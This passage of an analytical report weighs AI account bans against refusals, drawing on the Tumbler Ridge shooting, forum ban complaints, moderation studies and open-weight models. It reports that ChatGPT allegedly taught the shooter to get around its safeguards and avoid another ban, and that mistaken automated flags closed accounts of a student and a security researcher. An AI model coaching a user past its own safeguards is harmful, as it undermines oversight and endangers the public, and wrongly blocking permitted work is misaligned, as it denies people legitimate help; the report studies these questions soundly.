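About eight months later, on 10 February 2026, the former user, then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). About 25 other people were injured. Eleven days after the attack, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported on the ban.

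#### The second account

The ban hadn't kept her off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered her second account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

Descriptions of her second account differ slightly. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said she evaded the ban "by having a second account", which doesn't specify when she opened it. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, writes that she created it after OpenAI closed the first. What the company knew is in more serious dispute. In one of the lawsuits described in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI failed to act when she opened the second account. OpenAI maintains that it didn't know the account existed. In either case,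 the ban didn't end her conversations with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT may also have helped her return. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, writes that a Mother Jones journalist revealed some of the conversations in September 2026 and reported that the chatbot had taught the shooter to get around its safeguards. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds that it gave her tips on avoiding another ban. If that is right, refusals failed here too, on a request that directly affects whether bans can work.

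A ban also takes away the chance to respond to the user. The families complain in their lawsuits that ChatGPT never challenged the attacker or directed her to real-world help. It can do neither for someone who no longer has an account. Closing a potentially violent person's account and telling nobody leaves that person as dangerous as before, though in most cases keeping them as a customer would be indefensible.

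#### When to tell the police

OpenAI had begun to change its referral rules before the attack. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary writes that the company consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing "several months ago". It then loosened its criteria so that a conversation could qualify for referral even if the user hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She writes that OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025 if the new criteria had been in place.

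The letter's other promises to Canada included a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who come back, and periodic reviews of the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. In April OpenAI repeated the looser criteria in its public statement on violence and described a more thorough investigation for the most serious cases, with a structured assessment of risk. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. The premier of British Columbia called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

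Nobody can know whether calling the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. Courts may eventually establish more about the decision not to call. Plaintiffs filed seven suits in California in April and 30 more in September. The later complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that executives responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the executive named in the complaints took no part in the decision and that public relations played no role in it.

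OpenAI has asked the American court to send the cases to Canada. It argues that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who could give evidence are there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). British Columbia has also sued the company. The province's attorney general says that OpenAI refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). Without the conversations that the reviewers read in June 2025, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers' decision was reasonable at the time.

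Looser criteria will lead OpenAI to report more people who are dangerous and more who are innocent. A mistaken report may do much more harm than a mistaken ban. Futurism points out that somebody could impersonate an enemy, make violent threats to ChatGPT and get the police to raid that person's home. Its readers also worried about armed officers arriving during a mental-health crisis.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants a law requiring companies to report threats. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, doubts that stricter regulation would prevent such attacks, because the cause of an atrocity is often unclear. He also fears that stricter regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

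The mathematics of rare events supports Goldman's caution. In the earlier example, reviewers confirmed about six innocent users for every malicious one, and sending armed police to all seven would be a terrible policy. But police can respond to a report without a raid. They can quietly check whether the person has access to guns or has threatened anyone before, which an AI company usually can't do. Such an inquiry would raise p, which a ban never does. How well it would work depends on the police force, and a provider with users in nearly every country can't assume that every force would handle a tip responsibly.

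### Users who say one question cost them an account

The public would probably hear on a forum about a student who lost an account over a textbook question. *My Account got deactivated for asking a biology question*, by snipemanmike, describes a very similar case. The user, who wrote "I am not making biological weapons", says OpenAI closed the account after they asked GPT-5.5 Pro a single biology question, apparently taken from a meme. OpenAI rejected the appeal.

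A support agent replied that this "shouldn't happen if the question was harmless" and asked for the case number. After the user supplied it, the agent confirmed that OpenAI had reviewed the case and wouldn't change its decision, but gave no reason in the thread.

The agent's replies confirm that there was a case and that OpenAI considers it closed, but not the claim in the title. The account might have had earlier violations that the user forgot or left out, or someone else might have used it. OpenAI might equally have made a mistake and upheld it on appeal. A stranger can't tell which explanation is right without the user's history and the notice of closure, and OpenAI could hardly publish a customer's history on a forum to defend itself.

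A second post, *Help! Banned (API + everything) > OpenAI Recognized Their Error*, concerns cybersecurity. Its author claims to be a doctoral candidate who studies language model security, and says an automated flag for "cyber abuse" closed the account. According to the post, a human specialist then looked at the research and wrote that OpenAI had "incorrectly issued a warning", but the account stayed closed.

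The author's explanation, that a software fault prevents staff from undoing an automated final decision, is a guess. The warning and the closure could have been separate decisions, in which case withdrawing one wouldn't automatically reverse the other. Either way, if the quoted email is genuine, OpenAI's staff recognised a mistake and the user still had no account days later. A support agent promised to investigate and closed the thread, so the outcome isn't reported.

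The losses described in the second post include more than two years of conversations, some containing research notes and medical matters, and prepaid credits for OpenAI's programming interface. The question or prompt that supposedly led to these losses would have been one among thousands.

Two unverified posts can't establish that OpenAI bans people for asking ordinary questions. OpenAI's written policy reassures people who discuss sensitive subjects, but that isn't a reason to dismiss the posts, because the policy describes what the company intends to do and the users are complaining about mistakes. The most useful detail in both posts is that each user had a case number and a reply from staff, yet neither thread contains an explanation that the user could respond to.

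### Whose cases become public

Each of these sources had a reason to publish that affected which cases it included. Anthropic chose five cases from a larger number, and all five concern users it still believes it was right to ban. Some of the 42,000 bans it reversed in the first half of 2026 must also have been instructive, but its report is about threats and doesn't include them. Anthropic also withheld the countries and institutions, which was probably fair to the scientists but makes its account impossible to check.

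Parts of that account are credible because they don't flatter the company. A firm that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would have left out that the operator was back within days and that Claude wrote code for the platform. The Journal's story has a different slant, since insiders who think their employer handled a risk well seldom go to a newspaper. The Tumbler Ridge ban became famous because of what the banned user did afterward. OpenAI has banned other people for violent conversations, and the public never hears about those who hurt no one.

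Forum posts are skewed in the other direction. Someone whose appeal succeeded in two days is unlikely to post, and someone who deserved the ban can claim innocence without risking anything.

Individual ban cases can prove that something is possible, such as a banned operator returning within a week, but they provide very little evidence of how often it happens. The outcomes that would matter most for comparing bans and refusals are also the least likely to be reported. A would-be poisoner who gave up after a ban won't announce it, and a student who lost an account by mistake may have switched to another chatbot.

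## How users react and where they go

No published study has followed people after an AI company closed their accounts. The closest evidence comes from experiments on refusals and from social media, where researchers have tracked millions of users before and after a sanction. This evidence covers people who stayed on a service better than people who left.

### After a refusal

A single refusal drives away some users but not most. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this with a natural experiment. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model will sometimes refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. This means it is largely chance which users get a refusal. If those users then behave differently from the others, the refusal is probably the reason.

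Kireyev applied the method to 15 models in two large public collections of chatbot conversations. For about half of the models with precise results, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to re-engage. The others showed no clear effect. Even the largest effect amounts to only about one user in six. Both collections come from free services that are easy to leave, so a paying customer with two years of saved conversations might be slower to go. The logs also don't record whether those who left put the same question to another system.

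For one model, refusals seemed to increase engagement. Kireyev traced this to persistent users who retried the refused request.

Users' reactions depend heavily on how the system refuses. For *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 Americans to rate eight chatbot answers each, ranging from a flat refusal to full help. Participants were first told to imagine a motive, such as wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or wanting them to offend people. They liked every kind of refusal less than full help, but a partial answer lowered their opinion less than half as much as a flat refusal did. Refusals that gave a reason or offered an alternative fell in between. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) describes a similar result from 2024, in which users found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

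The imagined motive made little difference overall, but participants playing a malicious role resented correct refusals more than those playing an innocent role resented mistaken ones. An angry complaint is therefore poor evidence of innocence. The participants were acting, though, and a real student with a deadline might be much angrier.

The partial answers that Zheng and colleagues tested were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was missing, so a student could mistake one for the whole explanation. A partial answer that states what it leaves out might annoy people slightly more, but the student would know to look up the rest in the textbook.

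Some people come to accept a refusal later. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who used chatbots for mental-health support, one participant eventually decided that "it's just a machine trying to be safe". Another "opted for Gemini" after refusals from ChatGPT. In that case, refusals without a ban led to displacement, a sanctioned user's move to another account, model or source.

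### Threats and reminders

Social media companies have long used warnings as a step between removing a post and closing an account. *Short of Suspension*, by Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, tested the effect of a warning on Twitter in 2020. The researchers found 27 users whom Twitter had just suspended, and 4,327 of their followers who regularly used hateful language themselves. They randomly assigned each follower one of six warnings or none. The warnings told followers that Twitter had suspended someone they followed and could suspend them too.

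Before the experiment, an average of 7 percent of these people's tweets contained hateful terms. A warning cut that share by 0.7 percentage points, or a tenth, for a week. The researchers found no longer-term effect. The warnings came from strangers with about 100 followers each, so official warnings might work better, but they might also provoke a backlash that strangers' warnings don't.

Messages that stressed what users would lose if suspended were the least effective, though the differences between versions were small. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than by frightening them. If so, a provider could get much of the benefit by adding a polite notice to a refusal, without threatening to suspend anyone's account.

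An experiment by Twitter fits that explanation. When users were about to post a reply that looked offensive, Twitter prompted some of them to reconsider. *Reconsidering Tweets* (2021) reports that 20 percent fewer users in the prompted group than in the control group wrote five or more such tweets. The prompts did not reduce the total number of replies people sent.

Removing a single comment can have a lasting effect too. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, 2022) analyses 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scores comments and acts on those above a threshold. The study isolates the effect of removal by comparing comments just above the threshold with those just below it, which should be very similar. In threads of 20 comments or fewer, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people in the thread. People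 whose comments were deleted also commented less for a while, but this wore off sooner than the improvement in their behaviour. Hiding a comment instead of deleting it had no significant effect.

When Facebook made its penalties milder, it drew on data showing that nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days (Bickert, 2023, *How We’re Improving Facebook’s Penalty System*). It chose to rely more on explanations at first and typically to restrict accounts only from the seventh violation, but kept immediate penalties for serious offences such as terrorism and child exploitation. The 80 percent figure has no comparison group, so it can't show that warnings stopped users from reoffending. Many might not have broken the rules again anyway, because their first post was a slip or Facebook had misread it.

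It is unclear how far this applies to dangerous questions. A reminder can interrupt an insult, which is often an impulse, but it is unlikely to deter someone who plans to poison a relative. The pharmacology student has no bad habit to correct, so the only lesson they can draw from a warning is to avoid the subject.

### Telling people why

In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed from one of the site's discussion forums. Only 18 percent agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent did not understand the reason for it. Users who had received an explanation or had read the forum's rules were more likely to call the removal fair and to post again.

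Explanations may also improve conduct. A companion study, reposted as *Transparency in moderation really matters*, linked explanations to users' later behavior in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) summarizes this work as showing that people who receive explanations in a community tend to post better there afterwards. Neither study assigned explanations at random. Moderators may make more effort with users who seem likely to listen, which would make the explanations look more effective than they are.

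A much larger study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), examined 11.8 million Reddit removal notices sent between 2021 and 2025. Notices that used causal reasoning were associated with fewer repeat violations, but longer notices were associated with more, especially when the removed content was harmful or illegal. The researchers suspect that a long justification signals how serious the matter is and provokes people. Moderators might just as well write longer notices to the users who cause the most trouble. For AI providers, the safest reading is that a notice should be short.

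AI companies could copy a Facebook and Instagram policy that lets users with a first, non-severe violation either appeal or remove the strike by completing a short lesson on the rule. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that over 2.1 million Facebook users cleared a strike this way in three months. When Facebook asked what had happened, nearly half of those who answered said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35 percent chose "You misunderstood my post".

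Some of that 35 percent were no doubt making excuses, but the lesson lets a misunderstood user clear their record in minutes, without waiting for a reviewer to agree. Meta allows this only once in 12 months. An AI provider could offer the same option after a first flag on a question about toxins. A malicious user could click through the lesson too, but would gain little, since the system would still refuse dangerous requests.

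### Questions that people stop asking

Sanctions can also deter people who have never received one. A nurse who has read about account closures might decide not to ask how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of a penalty stops people from doing something lawful. This effect adds to the harm done by mistaken bans.

The best-known evidence on lawful reading comes from Wikipedia. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared views of articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the extent of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views fell at once and the longer-term trend worsened, although no reader had received a warning or lost an account. The study concerned government surveillance, which is more alarming than losing access to a chatbot, but it also involved sensitive topics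 on which anyone could find published information.

Reddit's removal notices give a rough measure of how much users withdraw after an actual sanction. Zhou and colleagues scored each user from 0 to 1 on how sharply their posting fell, and called a high score self-censorship. The average was 0.081 after removals for bad formatting and 0.145 after removals for harmful or illegal content. Under the study's formula, a user whose posting didn't change would score about 0.065, so removals for formatting had almost no chilling effect and removals for harmful or illegal content had a modest one.

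Even that modest effect may not be chilling in the usual sense. Someone who posts less after having illegal content removed may have had little lawful content to post. The score measures how much people wrote, so it doesn't show whether they held back lawful posts out of fear or decided against unlawful ones.

Users withdrew less after notices from accounts that looked automated than after notices from human moderators or a shared team account. Zhou and colleagues think that people take automated notices less personally. They also suggest that a shared team account makes an appeal seem hopeless, and a banned user may feel the same way about a support address. More than half of the automated notices concerned problems that time will fix, such as an account being too new, so the comparison between people and software isn't entirely fair. However, the pattern held within each type of violation.

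*Bystanders of Online Moderation* found that Reddit users who saw explanations of why other people's posts were removed went on to post more than similar users who hadn't. Seeing others sanctioned therefore doesn't always frighten people, and a minor sanction that is visible and explained seems to reassure them about what is allowed.

Users don't see each other's refusals or warnings, so they learn about an AI company's enforcement from headlines and angry forum posts about the worst cases. No study has measured how many lawful questions people keep from chatbots because of these reports. A provider could start by checking whether the share of ordinary questions about medicines and poisons falls after a widely reported ban.

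### When Reddit closed communities

Research on people who leave a service has concentrated on banned communities. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two communities from Reddit to websites set up by their leaders. Reddit stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, in February 2020. It banned r/Incels, a forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, in November 2017. The table covers the 120 days before and after Reddit's action in each case, and the posts include comments.

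| | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Users on Reddit before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| Users on the new site after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Posts on Reddit before | 2.95 million | 358,000 |
| Posts on the new site after | 2.67 million | 411,000 |

The number of users fell by about half in one community and by seven-eighths in the other. Posts dropped immediately, by 55 percent of the earlier daily average in the Trump forum and 73 percent in the other, according to trend lines fitted to the daily figures. Fewer newcomers also joined.

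The totals over the full four months changed much less. The Trump supporters wrote about 10 percent fewer posts than before, and the incel community wrote 15 percent more. Part of the difference is that the incel forum had been growing quickly before the ban, so the trend lines compare its activity with what continued growth would have produced. Activity among the Trump supporters also rose sharply in late May 2020, around the protests over the killing of George Floyd. Reddit's measures clearly shrank both groups, but the smaller groups still wrote a great deal.

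#### Who moved

The people who moved had been more active than the average member. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched users who kept the same username when they moved from Reddit. Those from the Trump forum had averaged 127 posts on Reddit, compared with 37 for all the forum's users. For the incel forum, the averages were 320 and 20.

Even these enthusiasts posted less after they moved. The typical matched user from the Trump forum posted about 43 percent less on the new site than on Reddit, and the typical one from the incel forum about 31 percent less, though the second estimate rests on only 286 people. The method misses anyone who changed names or went somewhere else.

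*Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) examined moves from Reddit to Voat, a similar site with looser rules, and also found that commitment mattered. Members of a banned conspiracy community who moved were much more likely than others to abandon Reddit completely. A small group of them did much to build the new community on Voat, where many kept talking to the same people as before. Bans still reduced the size and activity of both kinds of community in the study.

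If the same is true of AI, a ban will mostly stop people who were only mildly interested. Someone who typed a tasteless question about poison out of boredom probably won't bother to set up another account, but a person with a serious plan, whom bans are meant to stop, probably will.

#### Whether they became more extreme

The evidence is mixed on whether users become more toxic after they move. After Trump supporters moved, software that scores rudeness rated about 3 percent of their posts about favourite targets such as Democrats as toxic, up from about 2 percent, though the share later fell. The incel community showed no significant change. On Voat, the conspiracy theorists who had left Reddit for good were more active and more toxic than the other migrants.

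People who stayed on Reddit after its 2015 bans used much less hate speech in their new forums, according to earlier work cited by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. Joining forums with ordinary rules seems to have improved people's behaviour, but those who moved to sites of their own sometimes behaved worse. For a chatbot user, the equivalent of moving to such a site is switching to a model that refuses nothing.

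Individual bans have worked best against people everyone recognises. After Twitter banned Donald Trump in January 2021, he tried to post from the official presidential account, but Yildirim and colleagues note that Twitter deleted almost all the messages immediately. An anonymous customer who opens a new chatbot account under another name is much harder to spot.

### Why chatbot users can move more easily

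Banned communities shrank largely because most of their members didn't follow the leaders to a new site. A forum needs other people, so every member who stays behind makes the new one less attractive to the rest. A chatbot user doesn't need anyone else to move, so the student can open a rival's website, type the same question about botulinum toxin and have an answer within a minute or two.

A ban mainly hurts people who used the account for many purposes, since they lose things such as saved conversations. A malicious user who expects a ban can keep notes elsewhere and leave little of value in any one account.

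At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Search and network data also showed increased use of tools for bypassing internet blocks.

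The fall in output may have been smaller than it first appeared. In a later version of the study, which covered over 36,000 programmers, less experienced Italians briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones lost some productivity on routine tasks. The evidence that people quickly looked for ways to regain access is more relevant here. A ban on one account does less to discourage this than a national block, because the user can see that the service is still available to everyone else. Users also had far fewer good alternatives in April 2023 than they do now.

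The block is an imperfect guide to account bans because it affected a whole country at once, didn't imply wrongdoing by any user, and everyone expected it to end. The only documented case of displacement after a ban over dangerous science involves an operator banned by Anthropic, who returned within days and sent refused requests to a competitor. That operator ran a business built on evading restrictions, so the case doesn't represent ordinary users.

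### What open-weight models offer

A banned user can also turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision or an account that could be closed. How much a ban achieves therefore depends partly on how good these models are.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. The average gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The undated post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen.

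In late 2026, open-weight models still trailed the leading closed models by months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, first among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A four-month lag would have brought an open-weight equivalent in October, and an eight- to ten-month lag would bring one between February and April 2027. A banned user willing to work on a project for a year could wait for that equivalent. These lags are averages over general tests, though, and an open-weight model could trail by much more in biology.

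#### Weaker on purpose

A model that runs without supervision may still lack some capabilities. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) connects the decision to growing fears about AI-assisted hacking. Users can persuade a model to drop a refusal more easily than they can get it to supply material it never learned.

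*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing hacking skills lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5 to 81 percent, while its predecessor had scored 33 percent. A banned hacker who switched to the new Kimi would still get a much better hacking tool than the previous version. Other developers may not limit their models' hacking skills at all. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates.

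#### Models that don't refuse

Some open-weight models refuse very little as released, like DeepSeek V3.2 in the protein-design tests described earlier. People also modify models to make them refuse less. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) identified more than 8,000 online repositories of models modified in this way. The number of distinct models is lower, because some repositories hold repackaged copies. The count also doesn't show how many people use the models, or whether they use them for harmless purposes, such as writing fiction, or to hurt someone.

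The strongest models are too large to run on a laptop. Moonshot places Kimi K3.1 Pro in a class of models with about three trillion parameters, which would fill the memory of a large group of specialised chips. Most people who want to use it will go through a hosting company, which can set its own rules and keep its own records. Smaller models can run on a home computer but are less capable. A banned novice who wants privacy therefore has to accept weaker help, because a host might be monitoring what they ask.

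### What each sanction displaces

Suppose a student sends an AI system 1,000 messages a year and a classifier wrongly stops five of them. If the system only refuses those five, the student could take at most five questions elsewhere, assuming they don't leave in annoyance, whereas a ban would send all 1,000 elsewhere.

| | Refusal | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| What may move elsewhere | The refused question | All of the user's activity |
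| What the provider can still see | Later requests on the account | Nothing, unless the user returns and the provider notices |
| Which safeguards the user meets next | The same provider's | Another provider's, or none |

A malicious user who keeps an account still faces a system that refuses most dangerous requests, but after a ban may settle on a weaker system that refuses almost nothing. The ban makes the world safer only if the drop in ability matters more than the loss of refusals. No provider refuses everyone help with an ordinary step such as growing cells, so there the drop in ability matters more and the ban helps a little. For a request that the first provider would reliably have refused, the ban could leave the person with more help than before.

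A ban can still reduce risk if banned users switch to a worse substitute. The earlier estimate, that a ban reduces the risk from a malicious novice by 3 percent on average, assumed that nine out of ten banned misusers find equally good help. If the substitute provides only three-quarters of the help, the reduction rises to about 10 percent. A delay of some months can also matter, since it gives the police or a relative more time to intervene and the misuser more time to reconsider.

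The argument that banned users must settle for weaker models also supports refusals. A refused user who takes a dangerous question to a weaker model gets a weaker answer, and a student with a legitimate reason for asking keeps the account. A ban also forces the malicious user to do the harmless parts of the project with the weaker model.

#### Losing sight of the user

After a ban, the provider normally can't see what the person does next. Bickert reports a milder version of this problem at Facebook, where 30-day blocks on posting made it harder to spot patterns of violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. Facebook expected to identify persistent offenders sooner by using fewer such blocks.

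An AI provider faces a harder choice than Facebook did, because its chatbot helps the person the provider is monitoring. Keeping a suspect's account open is defensible only if the system refuses dangerous requests and someone examines the account. If no one examines it, the provider gives up the benefit of a ban and learns nothing.

If a banned user moves to another large provider, that provider may notice the same pattern, particularly if the first has passed on a warning, as Anthropic did with the operator. But if the user runs a model on their own computer, no company has a record of it. Bans are therefore most likely to deprive investigators of information about people with the skill and equipment to run such a model, who may also be among the most dangerous.

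#### How to measure it

Providers could measure some of this with their own records, using the method that Horta Ribeiro applied to Facebook comments. A provider could compare accounts that scored just above the threshold for a temporary suspension with accounts just below it, and see whether the suspended users later asked fewer dangerous questions, asked fewer harmless ones, or stopped coming back. The provider would not learn what those users did on other services.

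A provider could learn where banned users go by asking the people whose bans it has reversed. Anthropic, which restored about 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, could ask those users which systems they used while locked out, how quickly they switched, and whether they found the replacement worse. They would have little reason to lie. The answers would cover only people whom Anthropic now considers innocent, but if most of them found an adequate replacement on the first day, it would be hard to argue that a determined poisoner needs much longer.
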